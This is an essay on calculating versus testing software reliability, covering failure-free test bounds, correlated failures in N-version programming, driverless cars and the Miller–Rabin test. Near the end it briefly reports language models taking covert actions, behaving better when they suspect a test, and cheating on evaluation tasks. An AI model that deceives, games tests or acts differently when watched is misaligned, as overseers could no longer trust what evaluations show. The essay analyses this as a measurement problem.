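# Calculating the reliability of AI software compared with testing it

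## The claim and the terms it uses

The reliability of a piece of software is the probability that it does what its makers require of it. Engineers can estimate this probability by running the program many times and counting the failures, or they can calculate it from the program's design. A thousand runs without a failure are too few to distinguish a program that fails once in a million uses from one that fails once in a billion. But for some designed artifacts, such as circuits, programs with a machine-checked proof, and algorithms that make random choices, engineers can calculate a failure probability too small for any feasible test to confirm. Since the 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that developers should build advanced AI so that engineers can calculate its reliability this way.

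The random numbers that computers use to label files, payments and database records show how large the gap between calculation and testing can be. Usually nothing checks whether a number is already in use. If each label has 128 bits, each set by a fair and independent coin flip, the probability that two labels match is 2^-128, or about 3 in 10^39. A machine that had compared a billion random pairs every second since the Big Bang would have compared about 4 × 10^26 pairs, with about a one in 800 billion chance of finding even one match. No experiment will ever confirm the figure, but anyone who accepts that the flips are fair and independent can check it in one line. If they are not, the figure may be wrong. For example, a faulty generator that restarts from the same internal state after every reboot will produce duplicates.

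### Failure, and how to count it

A failure here means a breach of the specification, the written statement of what a system must and must not do. A system with no specification therefore cannot fail in this sense. For example, a program that takes a week to sort a list correctly has failed if its specification sets a time limit of one second, but not if the specification sets no time limit.

Engineers state the failure probability in one of two units. For a system that mostly waits, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, they give the chance of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. For a system that runs continuously, such as an autopilot, they give the chance of failure per hour of operation. They can convert one into the other if they know how often demands occur. For example, a shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands and faces one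 demand a year has a failure rate of about 10^-8 per hour, a much smaller number for the same reliability.

The number also depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in real operation. The same program can be excellent under one profile and useless under another. In a 2013 thread on the web forum LessWrong, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one commenter gave the example of quicksort, a standard method that sorts a list by picking one item, putting smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, and then repeating this on each side. In tests on a thousand large random lists, the running time will grow roughly as n log n, where n is the length of the list. But a few rare orderings make every split lopsided, and then the time grows as n², which for a million items means about 50,000 times as many steps. An attacker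 who has studied the program can construct such a list and stall the machine. If the specification has a time limit, the failure probability is close to zero for random lists and close to one for the attacker's.

Another commenter in the thread called this unfair to testing, since no serious tester would stop at random lists. That seems right, because most testers would also try a list that is already in order, which makes the simplest versions of quicksort very slow. But a tester who searches for inputs that cause lopsided splits has already looked at how the algorithm works, and is doing part of the calculation.

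From here on, "sampling" means drawing inputs at random from the operational profile, running the system on them, and taking the observed failure rate as the estimate. Sampling is attractive because it requires no understanding of the system, but it needs at least on the order of 1/*p* runs, where *p* is the failure probability the tester wants to claim.

A formal proof is a derivation, checked by a program, that a mathematical model of the system satisfies its specification. In the process that the 2026 essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes, a human or a machine writes the proof in a formal language, and then a short program called the proof checker tests each step against the rules of logic. Only the checker has to be trusted, so it doesn't matter how clever or untrustworthy whoever wrote the proof was. The theorem is about the model, though, and somebody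 still has to make sure that the physical machine behaves like the model.

### Estimates, bounds and guarantees

People who argue about reliability often confuse estimates, upper bounds and guarantees. An estimate is a best figure for the failure probability, and the true value may be higher or lower. An upper bound is a figure that the failure probability does not exceed, though the probability may be much lower. A guarantee rules out the failure, as long as its stated assumptions hold.

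The random labels can illustrate the difference between an upper bound, a guarantee and an estimate. Suppose a company issues a trillion of them and wants to know the chance that any two coincide. There are about 5 × 10^23 pairs, and the chance of at least one match cannot be larger than the sum of the chances for the separate pairs, which is about 1.5 × 10^-15. This sum is an upper bound, and it is small enough that the company doesn't need the exact value. If the company instead numbers its records 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the counter works, it has a guarantee that no two labels will coincide until the numbers run out. If it looked through last year's records for duplicates, it would get an estimate.

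Engineers mostly rely on bounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (an AI safety research organisation since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), gave the example of a bridge in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Civil engineers can calculate that a bridge holds at least 30 tons, and leave a margin, without predicting the exact weight at which it will give way. He added that asserting even this vaguer statement rigorously may take much of the theory needed for an exact calculation.

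In debates on AI, people who confuse the two terms usually treat a bound as a guarantee. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of the proof-based approach, complains that advocates of the approach mostly want failure rates of zero for complex software in the physical world, where engineers only ever have estimates. It says rough estimates would be a more reasonable aim but a much less interesting one, since nobody wants a DNA synthesis machine that makes a dangerous pathogen even 1% of the time. The objection to zero is fair, but there are other possible aims between zero and 1%. A well-founded bound of one in a trillion would be very interesting, and calculation gives that sort of number for the random labels.

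Guarantees also depend on assumptions. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption scheme only by factoring a certain large number into primes. Cryptographers called the scheme "provably secure", but its security still depends on the assumption that factoring is hard, which Rabin didn't prove. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) uses this case to warn that the phrase can mislead. Still, one assumption that thousands of people have attacked is easier to accept than a scheme whose weak points nobody can list.

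There is also a difference between being safe and having grounds to think so. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro distinguish a world with advanced AI that merely turns out to be safe from one in which humanity is extremely confident of its safety. A system can run without a fault for its whole service life even if its makers never had good reason to expect that.

### Designed, arbitrary and learned code

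Whether anyone can do the calculation depends on where the code came from. The makers of designed code chose its structure and can explain why each part works, as with the multiplication circuit in a computer chip. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of 32-bit numbers, and testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Engineers still have good reason to trust the circuit on untested pairs, because it follows the same few steps for every pair and they know those steps.

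Arbitrary code means any program at all, whether or not its structure can be understood. An example is a thousand-byte program chosen at random from all programs of that length. Yudkowsky's chapter again uses multiplication as the contrast. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it multiplies correctly. The theorem doesn't stop chip designers, because they only need to find one circuit they can understand, rather than judge every possible circuit.

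Learned code is a program produced by training, such as the weights of a neural network, the long list of numbers that determines its behaviour. Yudkowsky illustrates how it can fail with a famous story. Researchers for the US Army trained a network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all of the hundred other photographs they had held back. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, as he could find no first-hand report, but he regards this type of failure as a real concern for anyone who builds such networks. In the terms above, the researchers sampled properly but from the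 wrong operational profile, and nobody could find the mistake by inspecting the weights.

Learned code is not quite arbitrary, because training selects a program that does well on examples. We therefore know something about the program, though much less than a designer knows about a program they designed.

### How the argument entered writing on AI

The general idea is much older than its use in AI. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra included a chapter on the reliability of mechanisms in his *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). In a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes, he concluded that the confidence one needs "can only be reached by virtue of the structure of the mechanism". If so, programmers should choose structures that make such confidence possible, and he went on to ask which structures do.

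Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in the 2008 chapter, which he had drafted by August 2006. His model is the maker of a chip with 155 million transistors, who cannot patch the chip once it has left the factory and therefore proves the design correct beforehand. A human engineer chooses the next intermediate result to aim for, a complex theorem-proving program finds the formal steps that lead there, and a simple verifier checks them. The theorem prover could not do this alone because there are too many possible steps to search, and human mathematicians could not because they make mistakes. A person who makes one mistake per million steps when checking a proof would make about ten thousand in a proof of ten billion steps. Yudkowsky argues that the long proof is as reliable as a proof of ten steps when the mechanical verifier checks it.

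He then suggested that an AI able to rewrite its own code might combine the same two abilities, inventing changes as freely as a human and checking them as strictly as a verifier, and so keep its goals through a long series of changes. He only sketched this idea, without a calculated probability or a worked design, and said he would not explore it in detail. One premise is also out of date. The theorem provers of 2008 could not design and prove a whole chip unaided. But Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that OpenAI released a machine-checkable proof with its claimed solution of a long-standing problem about the equations of fluid flow. A reader who commented on Cook's post guessed that the computing cost one or two million dollars, perhaps a tenth of what the same formalisation would have cost in human hours. The figures are uncertain, but it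 is hard to dispute that the machine was cheaper.

In January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala questioned the Singularity Institute's plan in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. As they understood it, the institute would work out a perfect theory first and then hope to build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. They doubted that it would get there first, because a team willing to use messy methods moves faster. They also doubted that a proof would guarantee safety, since it might contain an error and any working program would have to depart from the theory. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving a "40% promise of safety", which multiplies out to 16%, to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. They wanted work on theory and on imperfect measures to go on in parallel, with the imperfect measures as a fallback. But they conceded that if the first AI was certain to improve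 itself beyond human control almost at once, pure theory might be the only option worth having, however slim its chances.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody at the Institute was seeking perfection. He worried that if each self-modification carried a small, independent chance of spoiling the AI's goals, failure would be almost certain over a billion modifications. He thought only methods that removed this independent chance at each step could help. He had met many people who thought their ideas were 40% likely to work. He judged the real chance to be zero, and thought they had not worked through the problem in enough detail to notice.

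The two sides agreed more about proof than their tone suggests. A commenter writing for the Institute accepted that complete proofs of safety were impossible and that several layers of protection would be necessary. The two sides disagreed about whether a figure like 40% meant anything. Nobody had calculated that figure from a design or measured it in trials, and the same is true of Yudkowsky's zero. Fox and Sotala's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are guesses, so the case for working on both approaches has to rest on how unsure everyone was.

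In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (August 2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, summarised one common view of transparency and reliability in AI. He did not present it as the field's consensus, which he found difficult to identify. On this view, black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, gives some confidence in a system, and inspecting the inside gives people further ways to check it. It also holds that many of the most useful AI methods, including neural networks, are among the hardest to inspect, while systems built from explicit logical rules are easier to inspect but less widely used.

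Muehlhauser had doubts about the common view. A system of 200 logical rules may be clearer than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but he was unsure whether that would still hold with 100,000 of each. He also asked whether labels such as "logic-based" predict how transparent a system is, and how much of the transparency comes from the system and how much from the tools used to inspect it. He quoted the computer scientist John Fox (not the Fox of the January debate), who warned in 1993 that a formal method is only as sound as the specification writer's ability to foresee the conditions of use.

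A commenter on LessWrong objected that transparency can do harm, since reviewers who read source code believe the comments and variable names and then test less. This is plausible for informal reading, but the objection is weaker for a formal proof because variable names don't affect the checker's result.

The question has returned because developers now train their leading AI systems instead of writing them, so nobody chose the structure that a reliability calculation would start from. Developers judge these systems mainly by testing them.

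Several researchers have proposed ways to make proof part of the process again. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a paper for the British research agency ARIA, suggests combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro would require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, so that people could check the proof without trusting the AI. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that, as neural networks become more intelligent, they will be able to export a growing share of what they have learned as ordinary code with a proof attached. That would turn learned code into designed code. To judge these proposals, one needs to know how much testing can establish by itself, when a calculation can establish more, and how much of the calculation still applies when nobody designed the code.

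## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose a tester runs a program *n* times on inputs drawn from the operational profile and sees no failures. The failure probability *p* could still be above zero, but the tester can calculate an upper bound on it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a thousand runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, and lowering it to 0.03% takes ten times as many failure-free runs.

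A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6. If one of the *n* runs fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs over 50% more runs to support the same claim.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 10^-4 per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
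| 10^-7 per hour | 30 million hours | 46 million hours |
| 10^-9 per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure probability were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty tests of this length would finish without a failure. Reading the figure as a 95% chance that the program is good enough requires a further assumption about how likely the different values of *p* were before the test. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), a guide for people who assess such software, interprets the figure this way. If the assessor starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, both readings give almost the same number.

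The last row of the table is the target for some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft, which must have a failure probability below 10^-9 per hour. The 3 billion hours of failure-free testing this requires would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines running side by side about 340 years. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, mentions a figure of 10^-12 per hour for some railway applications, which would take one machine about 340 million years.

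DO-178B, the guidance for aircraft software at the time, treated the available methods of estimating software errors as untrustworthy, so it set no numerical target for them and recommended good development practices instead. Littlewood agreed that such practices were necessary but found no evidence that they were sufficient to reach 10^-9. Even if the average reliability produced by a set of practices were known, any one program could be much worse than the average.

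### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, gave a Bayesian version of the limit, which starts with the assessor's beliefs before the test and updates them on the result. If the system has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). An assessor who knows almost nothing about the system might start by treating all values of λ as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight of *t*·e^(−λ*t*), so small rates count for more than large ones. Averaging e^(−λ*s*) over these weights gives a chance of *t*/(*t* + *s*) that the system survives the next *s* hours.

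When *s* equals *t*, this is one half. So after a year without a failure, the assessor can give only even odds that the system will run another year without one. To claim a 99% chance of no failure in the next thousand hours, the assessor needs 99,000 failure-free hours.

The figure of one half depends on the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who initially gave more weight to small failure rates, in proportion to 1/√λ, would get 71%. Neither starting belief gives a probability close to 99% for a period as long as the test. An assessor could claim much more with good reason to think that the program might contain no faults at all, but that reason would have to come from something other than the failure-free test.

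### Life-testing and debugging records

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether engineers could avoid the limit. Their main example was a system that must have at most a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission.

The simplest approach is life-testing, or running copies of the system under realistic conditions until one fails. A system that just meets the target fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

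Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. The number of tests needed depends on how many inputs the system handles during a mission, and a flight control program handles ten or more every second. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second to run, the same target would take 1.3 years of testing. At one input a month, it would take 16 days. They thought this would seldom help, because slow systems usually do more work per input and somebody also has to check each answer. But the exception may cover some machines that mostly wait for an emergency.

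Engineers can also try to use what they learn from debugging. Each time the program fails, they fix the fault and start again, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this trend and extends it to the latest version, so engineers don't have to test that version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the mission target is 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, which the curve reaches after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so the engineers would wait 340,000 years to see it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last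 bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These calculations generously assume that the trend continues far beyond the data. The growth model doesn't help because the last bug the engineers have to find causes failures about as rarely as the ones they want to rule out.

Real debugging data also show diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood describes, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the estimate less than four times as long. The common faults show up early, leaving many rare ones that each add very little to the failure rate. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. A program with a thousand such faults would still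 fail about every five years, and fixing one of them would make almost no difference.

Littlewood thought a worse problem for safety-critical software was that a fix can introduce a new fault. Engineers can't tell from the record before the fix how bad the new fault might be. He therefore suggested that a cautious assessor should treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free runs since the last change.

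### Programs that fail together

N-version programming was another way around the limit. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system outputs the majority answer. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3*p*². For *p* = 10^-6 that is 3 × 10^-12, but a tester would need only about three million failure-free runs of each version to support the 10^-6 figure.

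Butler and Finelli calculated that if these three programs run once a second and fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about 10^-8. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. Without assuming independence, engineers have to measure directly how often two versions fail together. Showing that this is rare enough takes as much testing as a single ultrareliable program would need.

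A long test can easily mislead engineers. Suppose each version of the software fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, any two given versions would fail together about once in 10^10 hours. If joint failures actually happen once in 10^7 hours, a hundred-year test will most likely include none. The engineers would conclude that the versions fail independently and claim that their system is several hundred times more reliable than it is.

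Engineers have physical reasons to expect hardware components to fail independently. They can put the components in separate boxes with separate power supplies and shield them from each other. Butler and Finelli pointed out that programming errors come from human reasoning, for which nobody has laws comparable to the physical laws that govern hardware.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass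 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. In fact, this happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

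Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is zero, and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. A shared education could not explain the shared mistakes either, because in the preliminary analysis every common fault occurred at both universities.

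Programs can fail together even if different teams write them in isolation. As Littlewood explains, some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one program suggests that the input is hard and that the next program is more likely to fail too. For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often.

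Knight and Leveson tested short programs, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and didn't know whether their result would extend to other applications. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Voting between versions does seem to help, but nobody can say how much in a particular case without measuring it. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. Other researchers ran similar experiments and confirmed the result.

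AI has made N-version programming cheap enough to try again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which can write and correct programs by themselves. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post about the experiment on the blog Shape of Code, agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs in three languages. The 48 programs that passed the entrance test were then tested on the same million inputs. The post compares the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed with the number expected if the programs failed independently.

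| Programs | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (Knight and Leveson) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' Pascal and Rust programs look worse than the students' by this comparison, with about 70 times as many joint failures as independence predicts. This is partly because the agents' programs failed less often, which makes the predicted number so small that even a few shared faults produce a large ratio. But the observed number of joint failures is almost identical in all three languages, which suggests that the agents made much the same mistakes whichever language they used. Anyone who hopes to get very reliable software by having AI agents write several versions and voting on the outputs has the same problem engineers had in the 1980s, which is that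 the versions tend to fail together.

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove independence for programs that fail often, but can never confirm it for programs that almost never fail. Engineers therefore had to either ask for less reliability, or give up on measuring it and find reasons to trust the software that don't come from experiments.

### What the test has to get right

The 3/*n* bound is a theorem, but it applies only if the trials match real use, somebody notices every failure, and the system stays the same. Assessors told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers want to plug in their hours of operation and read off a result. This generally doesn't work because these conditions don't hold.

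They insist that the test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use, not just a similar one. One of their examples is software with a maintenance mode, which lets a technician look at its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and while it is on, the software stops doing its normal job. Records of past operation usually contain no such cases, because nobody counts maintenance as operation. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software will occasionally fail, even though the old and new inputs differ in only one respect.

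Testing can also miss a dependency that nobody knows about if the test conditions always satisfy it. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured the assessors that the software in no way depended on GPS, the satellite navigation signal. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working. Tests with the signal present would not have revealed the dependency, however many hours they ran without failure.

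Independence between trials is easiest to defend when the system returns to the same starting state after each one, as many protection systems do. It is much harder to defend for an operating system, because its state depends on what has happened since it started. A single trial is therefore everything from start-up to shut-down, including all the inputs and their timing, and hardly any such sequence will occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood considered a client who wanted to use records of 10^8 failure-free hours of an operating system in a safety case. They could not see how anyone could show that future sequences would follow the same distribution, so the 10^8 hours do not support the reliability claim.

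Testers also need a test oracle, a way to recognise wrong answers. If the oracle catches a random half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, which the tester can make up for with more runs. No number of runs will help if the oracle never catches a certain kind of failure. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought doubts about the test equipment and the oracle had therefore become more important than the number of runs.

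### Where testing is enough

Despite these conditions, testing requires no theory of how the system works, so the same bound holds for designed, arbitrary and learned code. A test also exercises parts of the real machine that a designer might have left out of a calculation.

Failure-free testing works well when the target is modest. The software in the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that experts judged the evidence at licensing strong enough only for one in 1,000, which turned out to be enough for the whole plant. Engineers need about 46,000 failure-free demands for 99% confidence in the original figure, and they ran a test of this kind on the software after licensing. Ladkin and Littlewood think developers should routinely demonstrate the reliability their software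 needs, but they knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues that even a rough estimate of software reliability is useful. He imagines a system that fails if one mechanical part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part has a failure rate of 10^-5 and the backup 10^-2. Engineers often give the program an absurdly low rate such as 10^-31, which makes the single part look like the only thing worth improving. But if they can justify only 10^-2 for the program, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of 10^-4, assuming independence. The pair is then ten times as likely as the single part to bring the system down, so the engineers would do better to spend their money on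 the pair.

Ashmore also shows that testers can now run this many cases quickly for small programs. His team's test system ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, including the time to check the answers. At that rate, a machine with 32 cores would run the 4.61 million cases needed for a claim of 10^-6 at 99% confidence in under eight minutes. In less than a day, it could test every possible input of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million combinations. After an exhaustive test, the tester no longer needs the operational profile or the 3/*n* bound. Ashmore accepts that the method does not suit every program, since the same claim for software that runs continuously would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he thinks is barely plausible.

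Littlewood and Strigini say they never set a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. Other engineers often credit them with one anyway, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. A system can also be more reliable than testing can demonstrate. Some aircraft have excellent safety records, but their makers could not have proved that level of safety by testing before the aircraft entered service.

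### Driverless cars and language models

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the bound to driverless cars, which depend heavily on learned code. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

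Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. That was less than half of what Kalra and Paddock asked for, but a large fleet can cover the rest fairly quickly. The other conditions are harder to meet than the mileage. Waymo updates its software and expands to new cities, and under Littlewood's cautious rule every update would reset the count to zero. The national death rate also includes deaths on country roads and deaths caused by drunk drivers, while Waymo's taxis have mostly driven in cities.

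A peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is good evidence that the cars are safer in that respect, and it took far fewer miles than similar evidence about deaths would, because serious injuries are more common. But it doesn't bound the death rate unless one assumes that deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries.

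Language models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers made a model more aware of this possibility, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more.

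A clean record may partly reflect how models behave when they think they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 10% are then evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so the bound on its failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. If it recognises every test, the tester has no bound. Nobody knows the actual percentage, and a better model may well recognise more.

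Testers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate measures ability, not failure probability, but anyone counting failures in the same attempts would also have to decide how to score the cheating. More attempts at the same tasks would not remove the difference, because it comes from the scoring rule.

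## How a failure probability is calculated from a design

An engineer who knows how a system works can sometimes claim a failure probability far below 3/*n*, the upper limit that *n* failure-free runs support. The three main ways to do this are to split the failure into events common enough to measure, have the program make random choices with known odds, or prove that the program never gives a wrong answer. Each calculation leaves out some other cause of failure, which is often more likely than the failure it covers.

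### Multiplying the rates of the parts

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a simple example of splitting a failure into parts. ARC is a research organisation that wants to predict the behaviour of neural networks better than random trials can. Suppose a detector program reads everything an AI model writes and flags catastrophic outputs. Someone inspects the detector and finds that it flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a flag is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18.

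A tester who ran the model and waited for a flag would need about 10^18 runs to see one, which would take 32 million years at a thousand runs a second. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 50 minutes in all. This gives only a rough figure, because a million runs contain one occurrence on average and will often contain none. To measure each rate to within about 10%, the tester needs around 100 occurrences, which takes 100 million runs per condition, or less than four days in all.

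The assumption of independence affects the result far more than errors in the measured rates do. If all three rates are twice as high as the tester thinks, the product is eight times as high. Without independence, the three conditions might always occur together, and the probability of a flag would then be 10^-6. The measurements alone therefore support a bound of only 10^-6, and the remaining factor of 10^-12 comes from the assumption.

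Now suppose that in one run in a billion, a single event, such as a corrupted block of memory, makes all three conditions hold at once. The probability of a flag is then about 10^-9 plus 10^-18, which is effectively 10^-9, or a billion times the original answer. If engineers made each condition ten times rarer, the product would fall to 10^-21, but the total would still be about 10^-9. Adding a fourth condition wouldn't help either if the same event triggered it.

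Tests of the separate conditions are very unlikely to reveal this common cause. It raises each rate from 1 in a million to 1.001 in a million, and a tester would need around a trillion runs to notice the difference. Even if the tester recorded all three conditions in the same runs, three billion runs in which they never occurred together would only support a bound of 10^-9. To claim 10^-18, engineers need a reason from the design to believe that no common cause is more likely than that.

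Engineers can sometimes take measurements instead of assuming independence. Multiplying the rates is always valid if they measure the second rate only in cases where the first event has happened, and the third only in cases where both have. They can create such cases by switching off one safeguard and testing the next. But switching off a safeguard doesn't reproduce whatever would have disabled it in real use, such as a power cut, which may stop the next safeguard too.

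Independence matters much less when the failure of any single part can bring the system down. Engineers then add the parts' failure probabilities, and the sum is an upper bound on the system's failure probability whether or not the parts are independent. A very small calculated failure probability therefore deserves more suspicion for a system with backups than for one without them.

### Letting the program roll the dice

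Designers can also get independence by having the program make its own random choices. The best-known example is a test for prime numbers. Cryptographic programs need primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody can check such a number by trying every possible divisor. In *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, Rabin (1980) proved an error bound for a much faster method, now called the Miller–Rabin test.

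To test an odd number *n*, the program first writes *n* − 1 as 2^*s* × *m*, where *m* is odd. It then picks a random number *b* below *n*, called the base, and computes the remainder when *b*^*m* is divided by *n*. It squares this remainder up to *s* − 1 times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by *n*. If *n* is prime, the sequence of remainders either starts with 1 or contains *n* − 1. This is because, for a prime *n*, *b*^(*n* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1, and the only remainders whose squares give 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. If the sequence does neither, *n* is certainly composite (not prime).

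For example, if *n* = 25, then *n* − 1 = 2^3 × 3. Base 2 gives the sequence 8, 14, 21. It doesn't start with 1 and never reaches 24, so 25 is composite. Base 7 gives 18 and then 24, so 25 passes the test even though it isn't prime. Of the 24 possible bases, 25 passes only with 1, 7, 18 and 24.

Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at most a quarter of the bases let it pass. *Four primality testing algorithms* (2008) contains a proof about a page long for odd numbers above 9. Its main idea is that a base can fool the test only if the sequence behaves the same way, at the same step, for every prime factor of *n*. When *n* has three or more different prime factors, this happens for at most a quarter of the bases. Numbers with only one or two need a separate argument.

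If the program repeats the test with *k* independent random bases, a composite number passes every round with probability at most 4^-*k*. This bound is below 10^-18 for 30 rounds and equals 2^-80, or about 8 × 10^-25, for 40.

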